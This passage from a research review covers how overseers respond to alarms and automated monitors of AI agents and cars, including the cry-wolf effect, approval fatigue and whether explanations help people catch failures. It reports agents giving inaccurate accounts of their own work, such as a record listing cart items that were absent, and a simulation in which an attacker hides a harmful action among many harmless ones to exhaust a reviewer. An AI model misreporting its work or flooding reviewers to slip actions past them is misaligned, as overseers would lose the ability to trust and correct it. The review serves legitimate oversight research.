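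*Alarm system management* (Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce, 2015) reviews research on why clinicians disregard alarms. It defines informativeness as the proportion of alarms that successfully convey a specific event and how hazardous it is. Across healthcare applications, this proportion consistently ranges from 1% to 20%.

### Compliance and reliance

An overseer responds to a monitor by acting on its alarms (compliance) and by carrying on when it is silent (reliance). Joachim Meyer introduced this distinction in the early 2000s. In his analysis, a rational overseer's compliance depends only on the monitor's positive predictive value, the probability that there is a hazard when the alarm sounds. Reliance depends only on the negative predictive value, the probability that there is no hazard when the monitor is silent, so missed hazards don't matter for compliance and false alarms don't matter for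 reliance.

For an overseer who can't check an alarm, it pays to respond if:

share of true alarms × cost of a missed hazard > share of false alarms × cost of a needless response

If 4.5% of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile when a missed hazard does more than about 21 times as much harm as a needless response. A crash easily meets this condition, but a badly formatted file probably doesn't.

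A shield has already intervened by the time the overseer learns of it. The overseer complies by letting the intervention stand, and one who has stopped complying will override the shield or turn it off.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have seen many false alarms tend to respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on the effect, with 256 students in total. The participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system showed a green light for a good container and a red light for a faulty one. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass.

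Every participant used the same alarm system, which caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied only how common faults were, from about 5% to about 80% of containers, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Participants first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then learned the true figures.

In the first experiment, 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. They responded to nearly all alarms when 70% or 90% were true, but eventually to only about 16% of alarms when 10% were true. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all.

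Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to score points here. Participants lost two points for either passing a faulty container or reworking a good one. When 30% of alarms were true, someone who ignored them all would be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) for someone who responded to a random 30% of them. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, and participants with fewer true alarms completed more orders.

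Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, appear to have used the same experiment to study trust. Participants' estimates of how often the alarms were true predicted their responses better (a correlation of 0.65) than their ratings of trust did (0.35), and they found no sign that the estimates affected responses through trust. Trust was lowest when half of the alarms were true, and higher when nearly all were false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were. If so, an overseer could report a fair amount of trust in a monitor while ignoring nearly everything it flags, which is another reason to doubt questionnaires about trust.

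The rational strategy in the experiment would be poor in a real plant, where a missed fault can be far worse than a needless repair. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend taking the choice away from operators when nobody can check the alarms. If most alarms are true, the response can be automatic, which is roughly what a shield provides. If most are false but misses are very serious, operators should be required to respond every time, as airline pilots usually are with collision-avoidance alerts.

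### When the overseer can check

The second experiment, with 80 new participants, added a button that opened an image showing whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the participant couldn't do arithmetic.

This nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when only 10% of the alarms were true, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more. As a result, they made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They handled 98% of alarms correctly when 10% were true, but only 82% when 70% were true, because they often responded to the more reliable alarms without checking.

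Participants were also more willing to risk a needless repair than a miss. Ignoring an alarm that is 10% likely to be true carries the same chance of error as obeying one that is 90% likely to be true, and both errors were scored the same. Yet participants checked the first kind and often obeyed the second without checking. The chemical plant story may have made misses feel worse, or people may generally find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following an alarm.

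Checking alarms reduced the number of orders participants completed. Those whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. At eight seconds per check, the overseer of the 10,000-step agent would spend 28 minutes on 209 alarms, or about three minutes for each real hazard. Eight seconds per check may be reasonable for an agent that edits files, but it is too long for a driver.

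Two further experiments, with 60 participants each, made checking harder. In one, raising the time per check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. In the other, giving participants a third task reduced it more. Participants who received 10% true alarms now ignored most alarms, although those who received 30% still checked most of them. An option to check may therefore not prevent the cry-wolf effect when the overseer is busy and alarms are as unreliable as in the 10,000-step example.

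*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people did another task while using an imperfect alarm or similar aid. When the share of alarms that were true rose by 10 percentage points, the share people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. People checked alarms more often than they obeyed them without checking when fewer than roughly 70% of the alarms were true. The pattern agrees with the plant experiments, but only three of the studies had usable data on checking alarms, so the 70% figure is rough.

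An explanation can speed up checking by telling the overseer where to look, but reading it doesn't replace the check. The image in the plant experiments was always accurate, but an explanation such as "object four metres ahead" comes from the same camera and software as the decision to brake and repeats their mistakes, so the driver still has to look at the road. A guardrail message that a folder holds the only copy of some measurements gives the researcher a specific claim to check, unlike a "high risk" label.

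### Whether false alarms also weaken trust in silence

Several experiments suggest that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. This differs from Meyer's analysis, in which misses also reduce only reliance but false alarms reduce only compliance.

According to Schuler's summary, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared participants who had no aid, a perfect aid, an aid that made only false alarms or an aid that made only misses. The imperfect aids were right 60% of the time. The aid with misses lowered reliance, while the one with false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance. Participants whose aid made false alarms also did worse at their other task than those with no aid.

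Few aids make only one kind of error, so Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used aids that made both. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with red or green cues shown before the images. In two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time. In the other two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time. The experimenters measured how much each cue changed participants' readiness to report the digit, compared with images that had no cue.

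Participants relied on green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but not when red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though the green cues were equally accurate in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with red ones, but with only about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The four plant experiments found no such spillover. Participants relied on green lights that were 98% accurate even when 90% of the red lights were wrong. But changing the frequency of faults moved the accuracy of red and green lights in opposite directions, so the people with the most false alarms also had the most dependable green lights. This could have hidden some loss of reliance on the green lights, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the experiments to detect it.

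The stakes may also affect how people respond to alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, gave 72 students a similar search task and let them look at an image again for a small penalty. Half of them believed they were screening for cancer, and the others were sorting two types of tissue. Among people whose aid gave many false alarms, those in the cancer version looked again often after both kinds of cue, and much more than those in the tissue version. The statistics support an effect of the stakes on how often that group checked overall, but the pattern across the two cues is less certain because it comes from comparing averages.

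Accepting more false alarms to reduce misses can improve performance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. For one group of 12, the standard alert had ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 encounters. For another 12, it had four misses and 16 false alarms. The second group was much better at telling dangerous aircraft from harmless ones and kept the cursor closer to the target.

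Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the size of the improvement. About 70% of the second group's alerts were still true, and the researchers warn against assuming the same benefit where most alerts are false. For monitors of rare hazards, their result therefore doesn't justify accepting many more false alarms to avoid a few misses.

There is strong evidence that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Whether false alarms also reduce reliance seems to depend on the task and the stakes. If they do, an overseer who gets many false alarms may check more often when the monitor is silent, which is tiring but could catch a few misses.

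### Alarms that state how likely the hazard is

A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as yellow for a possible hazard and red for a probable one. The levels let the overseer treat weak and strong evidence differently, though they don't make the monitor more accurate.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three versions of the plant alarm with 44 students. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Every version flagged 68 containers and was equally good at detecting faults, but they divided the 68 alerts differently. Participants couldn't check any of them:

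| Version | Alert | Share true | Participants responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

(Green, for a container that seems fine, counts as one of the states or stages.)

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the two-state alarm. The improvement came mainly from fewer responses to false alarms. The number of misses didn't differ significantly, so the extra stages saved work but weren't shown to improve safety.

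The yellow alerts show why. In the three-stage version, about 15 of the 52 yellow alerts concerned faulty containers. Participants responded to only 12 of the 52, so they must have let at least three flagged faults through. They couldn't tell which alerts were real, so they probably let through closer to 11 or 12. In the four-stage version, participants responded to only one of the 34 yellow alerts, about six of which concerned faulty containers.

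Wiczorek and colleagues point out that a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well as the four-stage one. Participants treated yellow almost like green and responded to most amber and red alerts, so they may have in effect used the four stages as two.

Other results are mixed. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, a three-level alert gave no general benefit and had some drawbacks. In the first experiment, pilots who used it kept the cursor less steady, and when the cursor was hard to control, the alert also slowed their responses. Schuler describes an older experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which likelihood alarms instead helped only when the other task was hard. That experiment had just six participants, who each completed roughly 8,000 trials. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots could see the aircraft, so an estimate of the danger may have been less useful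 to them than to the plant operators, who had no other information.

A shield or guardrail that computes a score could easily display alarm levels, and DreamGuard's pass, hold and block verdicts resemble a three-stage alarm. But the score isn't the share of alarms that are true. A shield's reported 6.9% risk of a crash is a probability in its world model, and a classifier's "hazard 0.91" may not correspond to any measured frequency. To label a level "about one in three of these is real", designers have to count how often past alerts at that level were true, in conditions like those the overseer will face.

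### What this predicts about explanations

In the 10,000-step example, the overseer would read about 209 explanations, but none for the hazard that the monitor misses about once every 20,000 steps. Explaining alarms therefore doesn't directly help the overseer catch missed hazards, but it could still change what the overseer does when there is no alarm.

The alarm experiments suggest that explanations could either lower or raise an overseer's trust in the monitor's silence. If the explanations make it obvious that many alarms are false, the overseer may lose confidence in the monitor generally and check more when it is silent, like the participants who stopped relying on accurate green cues. If the explanations sound competent and the overseer rarely finds out which alarms were false, the overseer may trust the silence more. The second case seems more likely with a shield, because its true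 and false alarms are hard to tell apart afterwards.

This leads to the prediction that, where overseers get little feedback about false alarms, clear explanations will make them check less when the monitor is silent and catch fewer of the hazards it misses. The alarm experiments above can't test this, because they gave participants colours and brief status messages without reasons. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same alarms and the same planted misses, but showing explanations to only one. The prediction would be wrong if the group with explanations checked as often during silence and caught as many misses as the other group.

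Checking less is sometimes reasonable. The overseer in the example would have to check about 19,600 silent steps to find one miss, which nobody will do. If all the misses fell within the 5% of steps that the agent takes at night, checking only those steps would take about 980 checks per miss, a twentieth as many. The most useful thing an overseer could learn about silence from an explanation is therefore when misses are more likely.

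### Reviewer load and approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask their user to approve one action after another. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading such requests closely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents encourage this fatigue because one person has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan and judge the safety of each step at the same time. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training in recognizing fatigue, and rotating reviewers. This is a position paper, so they give reasons for these measures but don't test them.

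Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask whether sending more actions to a reviewer could make an agent less safe. Turan labelled 125 actions of a coding agent, many of them deliberately difficult: 42 safe, 52 needing approval and 31 that a guard should block. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The simulated guard allows actions below a threshold and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of stopping a dangerous action is:

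the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews beyond capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews. The chance of stopping a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th. These are the results for three capacities:

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
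|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, reviewing every action is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to become less reliable.

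No people took part in the simulation. Turan states that the benefit of fewer reviews follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The figure of two percentage points per review is also an assumption, and the simulated reviewer never recovers. If the formula applied to the 209 alarms in the earlier example, and they all came in one sitting, the overseer would handle more than two-thirds of them at the lowest level of reliability. The model gives good reason to measure how real reviewers tire, but designers shouldn't use its percentages to set a threshold.

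The same paper asks whether reviewers would even agree on which actions are risky. Three of them labelled the 125 actions, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. This statistic corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance alone would make two reviewers agree on 40% of actions, a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed on about 71%. People usually call a kappa of 0.52 moderate agreement.

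These reviewers were language models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, so some disagreement was built in. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. People may agree more or less than these models did, but the result illustrates a difficulty in counting a guardrail's false alarms. Whether "install this package" deserved an alarm depends partly on how much risk the user accepts, so two overseers of the same guardrail could reasonably report different shares of true alarms.

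It is also unclear whether people respond poorly because of the number of requests or their quality. In Turan's model, every review tires the reviewer equally, whether or not the action was dangerous. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce found that hospital research doesn't support the idea that the total rate of alarms directly causes poor responses, and that researchers most often link poor responses to how informative the alarms are. Approving a command may take more effort than hearing a beep, so the number of requests could matter more for agents than in hospitals. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected can't be used to separate the two explanations, because users who turned off their approval prompts were avoiding requests that were both numerous and mostly harmless.

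If reviewers do worse because they get too many requests, designers should limit even well-founded ones, and a long explanation with each would add to the load. If the trouble is that too many of the requests are needless, removing those matters most, and a reviewer could handle many good ones. An experiment could separate the two effects by independently varying the number of requests and the share that are dangerous, then counting how many dangerous actions people approve.

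## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch failures

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a formal shield's explanations help overseers detect failures. The *xSRL* experiment measured understanding, not detection. The evidence therefore comes from related tasks, in which people diagnosed stopped robots, reviewed software agents' work, judged fraud alerts, read medical images or drove in a simulator.

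To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who get only an alert or prediction with people who get the same one plus a reason. Some well-known studies lack this comparison. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) give the example of a study in which five anesthesiologists were better at recognizing when a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen with a model's prediction and explanation than with neither. The prediction alone might have helped just as much.

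The monitor also has to be wrong some of the time. If every alarm and every reason is correct, participants do best by believing whatever they read, and the experiment can't show whether explanations falsely reassure them.

### Diagnosing a failure that everyone can see

The best evidence that explanations help comes from *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021). A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, but one of six problems stopped it. For example, the object might be out of reach or hidden from view, or the robot's motor controller might have failed. Participants saw the robot's actions before it stopped and pictures of the final scene, then identified the cause and a fix.

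The 70 participants had no training in robotics. The researchers excluded ten others who had solved every practice case without help. Each participant first diagnosed six failures without an explanation, and then 12 more as a member of one of five groups of 13 to 15 people. The first group still got no explanation. The second read only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. The third also read the context, in this case that the object was hidden from view. The fourth and fifth groups got the same information as the second and third, respectively, plus the last step the robot had completed.

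Explanations with context helped people identify the cause significantly more than no explanation did, and also more than explanations that only described actions. Context was also significantly better than no explanation for choosing the fix, but its advantage over naming the failed action was less clear. In an earlier experiment with 45 people, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) found that context led to significantly more correct fixes than naming the action.

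This is fairly close to an explained intervention, because a machine has stopped and a person has to decide what to do. But participants always knew that the robot had failed, and the explanations in the main experiment were always right. The explanation "the object is hidden from view" also nearly gives away the answer. The result shows that non-experts can use a correct diagnosis, but not that they would notice a failure by themselves or recognize a wrong diagnosis.

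A follow-up with 41 people, also in the 2021 paper, used explanations generated by a neural network. The researchers trained ten versions, which produced the right explanation about 82% of the time on average, and used the best one. Its explanations helped people identify causes about as well as the scripted ones did. For fixes, the improvement over no explanation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060). Das and colleagues don't report separately how people did when the explanation was wrong, although those cases would be the most informative for an overseer.

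Participants in the 2020 experiment also reported how confident they were that they had identified the failed action. Both kinds of explanation raised this confidence and made the answers more accurate, so the extra confidence was justified. However, people who read only which action had failed chose fewer correct fixes than those who also read the context, so an overseer could be rightly confident about what went wrong and still choose a poor remedy.

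### Finding errors in an agent's finished work

People who oversee software agents often have a harder job, because the agent reports success and nobody has told them that anything is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged the correctness of its answers, half of which were wrong.

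Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display, which was a long record of the agent's steps and screenshots, and four with a redesigned display. The redesign added a list of the task's requirements, each marked with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the participant to the relevant passage or screenshot.

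| Measure | Ordinary display | Redesigned display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time per judgement, when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, and then reduced slightly to correct for small samples. Participants who caught an error took 41 seconds less with the redesign, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the ratio is −0.67 and the corrected value is −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

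Participants made 48 judgements with each display and got 35 right with the ordinary one and 37 right with the redesign. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two additional correct judgements came from accepting more right answers. The redesign thus made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors, which is false reassurance as defined earlier.

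There is too little data to show how large this effect is. The confidence result is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the time saving includes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

The marks may explain the extra confidence, because the researchers assigned them by hand, following the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as calculations, and missed an error elsewhere.

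In an earlier round of the same research, an inaccurate record misled a participant. The participant asked the agent to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The record listed all three items as being in the cart, but the cart contained only two.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people on errors that the display did not reveal. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks did not detect. If we treat the checks as a monitor, these cases correspond to correct silence, an explained true alarm and a miss.

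Participants readily identified the defect when the checks failed. They resolved the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence hardly depended on whether they had succeeded:

| | Silent defects resolved | Confidence if resolved | Confidence if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 | 4.30 | 4.12 |
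| Second round | 18 of 35 | 4.22 | 3.94 |

Participants saw the results of their first three programs before the second round. They resolved more defects in that round, possibly because of the feedback or practice, but their confidence did not predict success any better.

Time spent and self-rated thoroughness tracked detection more closely. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time probably went into repairs. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the defect (4.14 out of 5, versus 3.49). Asking overseers how carefully they checked may therefore reveal more than asking how confident they are.

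An alarm may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This comparison is weak evidence, because the tasks varied greatly in difficulty and only six people contributed to the second figure. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure.

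Every failed check came with an explanatory comment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the alarm, but it does show how poorly people may do when a monitor misses something.

### Learning about a monitor's limits

The instructions in the programming study told participants from the start that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the program met every requirement. Some hope that explanations will teach overseers this kind of limitation, but participants who had been told about it still failed to resolve most of the silent defects. The warning was not enough, though it may have helped somewhat, since there was no group without it to compare against.

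People likely miss failures partly because checking takes effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some had started to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. They were experienced programmers, so they probably knew that tests can miss errors.

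Explaining why a system makes mistakes can even make people rely on it more. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, and an automated aid gave its own opinion. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, including when the trust was unwarranted.

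The explanation helped when the aid was reliable, because it stopped people from rejecting good advice over a few mistakes, but it did harm when the aid was unreliable. Knowing why errors happen may make them seem forgivable without making it easier to tell which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a car's shield brakes for a plastic bag, and the driver learns that the camera sometimes mistakes bags for solid objects. The driver may trust the shield again, even though it will brake for bags just as often.

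The explanations in the soldier experiments covered the aid's errors in general, not a particular verdict, so they resemble a message such as "this monitor may miss unlit objects" more than an explanation of an intervention. Such a message could help if it led the overseer to watch the road at night, but it could do harm if it only made the monitor seem honest. Dzindolet and colleagues' results are a reason to measure which of these happens.

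### Deciding whether to believe an alert

Fraud analysts do much the same job as a guardrail's human reviewer. At the online retailer where Amarasinghe and colleagues ran their experiment, a model scores each purchase for risk. Software approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high ones, and analysts review most of the rest. They can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

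Three professional analysts reviewed 500 past transactions in each of seven versions of the display. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in their normal work. The explanations came from three common methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and listed the six features that most influenced the score. To test whether the content mattered, the researchers also made two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

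| What analysts saw | Time per transaction | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Sure of their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79 seconds | 49% | 9.5% | 12% |
| Data and score | 51 seconds | 49% | 8.9% | 24% |
| Data, score and real explanation | 58–67 seconds | 38–41% | 9.7–11.6% | 27–36% |
| Data, score and random features | 56 seconds | 39% | 9.0% | Similar to score alone |
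| Data, score and irrelevant details | 62 seconds | 30% | 9.7% | Similar to score alone |

(Revenue lost is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. It counts an undetected fraud as much worse than a wrongly declined purchase.)

The score saved analysts a lot of time, but adding explanations slowed them down somewhat without improving their decisions. Analysts felt more certain with explanations, significantly so for two of the three methods, but they didn't catch more fraud. They may have caught less. The drop from 49% to about 39% was not statistically significant, but each version contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

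Analysts rated the quality of information in the fake explanations much lower than in the real ones, yet their decisions were about as good with either. Real explanations made the analysts feel better informed, but their content apparently made little difference to what the analysts did. Despite the extra confidence, they asked senior colleagues for help no less often.

The main weaknesses are that there were only three analysts and they all saw the versions in the same order. They saw the data alone first, then the score and then the explanations, with the fake ones last. They may have become faster with practice or learned to ignore the explanations.

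Artificially frequent hazards can distort a test of explanations, as an earlier experiment with the same analysts shows. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), half of the transactions were fraudulent, and analysts could only approve or decline. They were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57 to 60% with explanations. The score seemed to mislead them and explanations seemed to partly correct this, although the difference between the score alone and the explanations was not statistically significant. In the more realistic experiment, the score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, and accuracy with explanations was similar, at 81 to 83%.

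In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to their organization's past decisions. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a display that adds this kind of context by showing similar earlier cases as evidence of how far to trust an alert. Fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank found it useful and easy to use. Similar cases could help more than a list of features because they bear on whether the model is right. But the retailer's analysts also rated their explanations well, so analysts' approval is a poor substitute for counting the frauds they catch. There seems to be no comparable experiment with security analysts, who do similar work.

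*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested misleading predictions more directly, with clinicians. Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases, with pneumonia and heart failure among the possible diagnoses. They saw predictions from AI models, some of which had been deliberately given a systematic bias. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them.

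A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased models seriously reduced their accuracy, and explanations did not help them recover, even though the explanations pointed to the error. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted a model's use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

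This result is among the most relevant to monitors that explain their interventions, because it comes from a large, randomized experiment with trained people and predictions that were sometimes wrong. The clinicians judged a prediction, whereas a shield's overseer judges an action the shield has already taken. But both may receive a faithful explanation of a bad decision, and in this experiment such explanations were not enough for the clinicians to catch the errors.

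Explanations may also add little when the predictions are good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Since the surgeons went through the three stages in that order, practice could account for part of either increase.

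### Responding within seconds

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), people in a driving simulator decided how to respond to an automated car's suggestions about overtaking, choosing a route or avoiding a collision. The researchers used ratings from a separate survey to calculate which choice best balanced safety and time. Drivers came close to that choice when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious decisions regardless of what the car suggested.

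All the drivers got suggestions, and the experiment didn't test adding reasons to them, so it doesn't show what an explanation would do. But if drivers in a hurry ignore a suggestion, they are unlikely to make good use of a reason for it. The paper also cites an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which a system manual did not help drivers who had to take over. Neither experiment tested short messages during the drive, such as "camera blinded by the sun" or "hazards on the left may go undetected." These might work better than a manual because they show the driver where to look.

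*Safety with Agency* reports the experiment closest to a real shield, a racing study that measured how overrides felt to drivers but didn't give them reasons for the overrides. The 83 participants drove in a realistic simulator. Of these, 29 had a conventional safety filter that took over at the last possible moment, 29 had a filter that changed their steering and pedal inputs earlier and more gently, and 25 had no filter.

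The gentle filter intervened 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the other filter, but changed the driver's input by about 40% less on average. Drivers felt significantly more in control with it, found the ride smoother and were more satisfied. Crashes and departures from the track did not differ significantly between the two filters. So people can have quite different opinions of two filters without any detectable difference in safety. An experiment on explanations would have to use the same filter in both groups, because otherwise the effect of a smoother override could be mistaken for the effect of a better explanation.

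The ratings also show that trust is hard to interpret. Participants knew only that they might receive AI assistance, so the group without a filter also rated an "AI Assistant" that they did not have. The researchers used this group's ratings as the baseline for trustworthiness and competence. They suggest that visual cues could reduce drivers' confusion about overrides, but warn that cues might change how people drive in unintended ways.

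### Three possible reasons why the results differ

An explanation could help by making the system easier to check, by covering the error that occurred, or by giving the reader a claim they can verify. None of the experiments varied these properties separately, so the classification below involves some judgement.

| Experiment | Made checking cheaper? | Covered the error? | Could the reader verify it? | Result |
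|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot failures, Das and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the main experiment | Often, but not for hidden faults such as a broken controller | Better diagnoses |
| Failed code checks, Dissanayake and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running the code | People readily found the defect |
| Camouflaged soldier, Dzindolet and colleagues | No | Only in general terms | Not for a single verdict | More reliance, even when unwarranted |
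| Web agent, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Yes | Not when the agent misjudged a requirement | Yes, on the web | Faster, but no more errors caught |
| Fraud alerts, Amarasinghe and colleagues | No | Not directly | Only partly | Slower, with no better decisions |
| Biased diagnoses, Jabbour and colleagues | Possibly | Yes, by showing irrelevant evidence | Only with the right medical and technical judgement | No recovery from the bias |

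The effort of checking explains some of the results. It fits the fraud experiment, where explanations gave analysts more to read and did not improve their decisions, and the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, where an eight-second check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. But it can't explain the web agent experiment, where checking became faster and people caught no more errors. They seem to have used the time they saved to finish sooner. That is a sensible choice for someone with a lot to review, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Easier checks improve safety only if people make more of them or check in a better place.

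More of the evidence fits the idea that explanations help when they cover the error. People did well when the explanation identified what had gone wrong, as with the stopped robot and the failed code checks. They did badly when it repeated the agent's mistake or when there was no alarm at all. The diagnosis experiment is the main exception, because clinicians still followed the biased model even though the explanation exposed the error. Covering the error therefore seems very helpful but not sufficient.

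This is a problem for catching a monitor's misses, which its explanations are least likely to cover. Explanations are more likely to expose false alarms, because they can include the faulty evidence, such as a "solid object" that the driver can see is a plastic bag.

The difficulty of verifying the explanation partly explains the clinicians' results. A driver needs no training to recognize a plastic bag, but a clinician who sees that a model relied on bone density will catch the bias only if they understand what the highlighted area means, know that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then distrust the prediction.

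Verification matters less when explanations are always right. People in the main robot experiment couldn't see a broken motor controller, but they benefited from reading about it because the explanation was correct. Believing a wrong explanation would have hurt them. People also may not verify an explanation even when they can. Participants in the web agent experiment had the whole web available and still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers.

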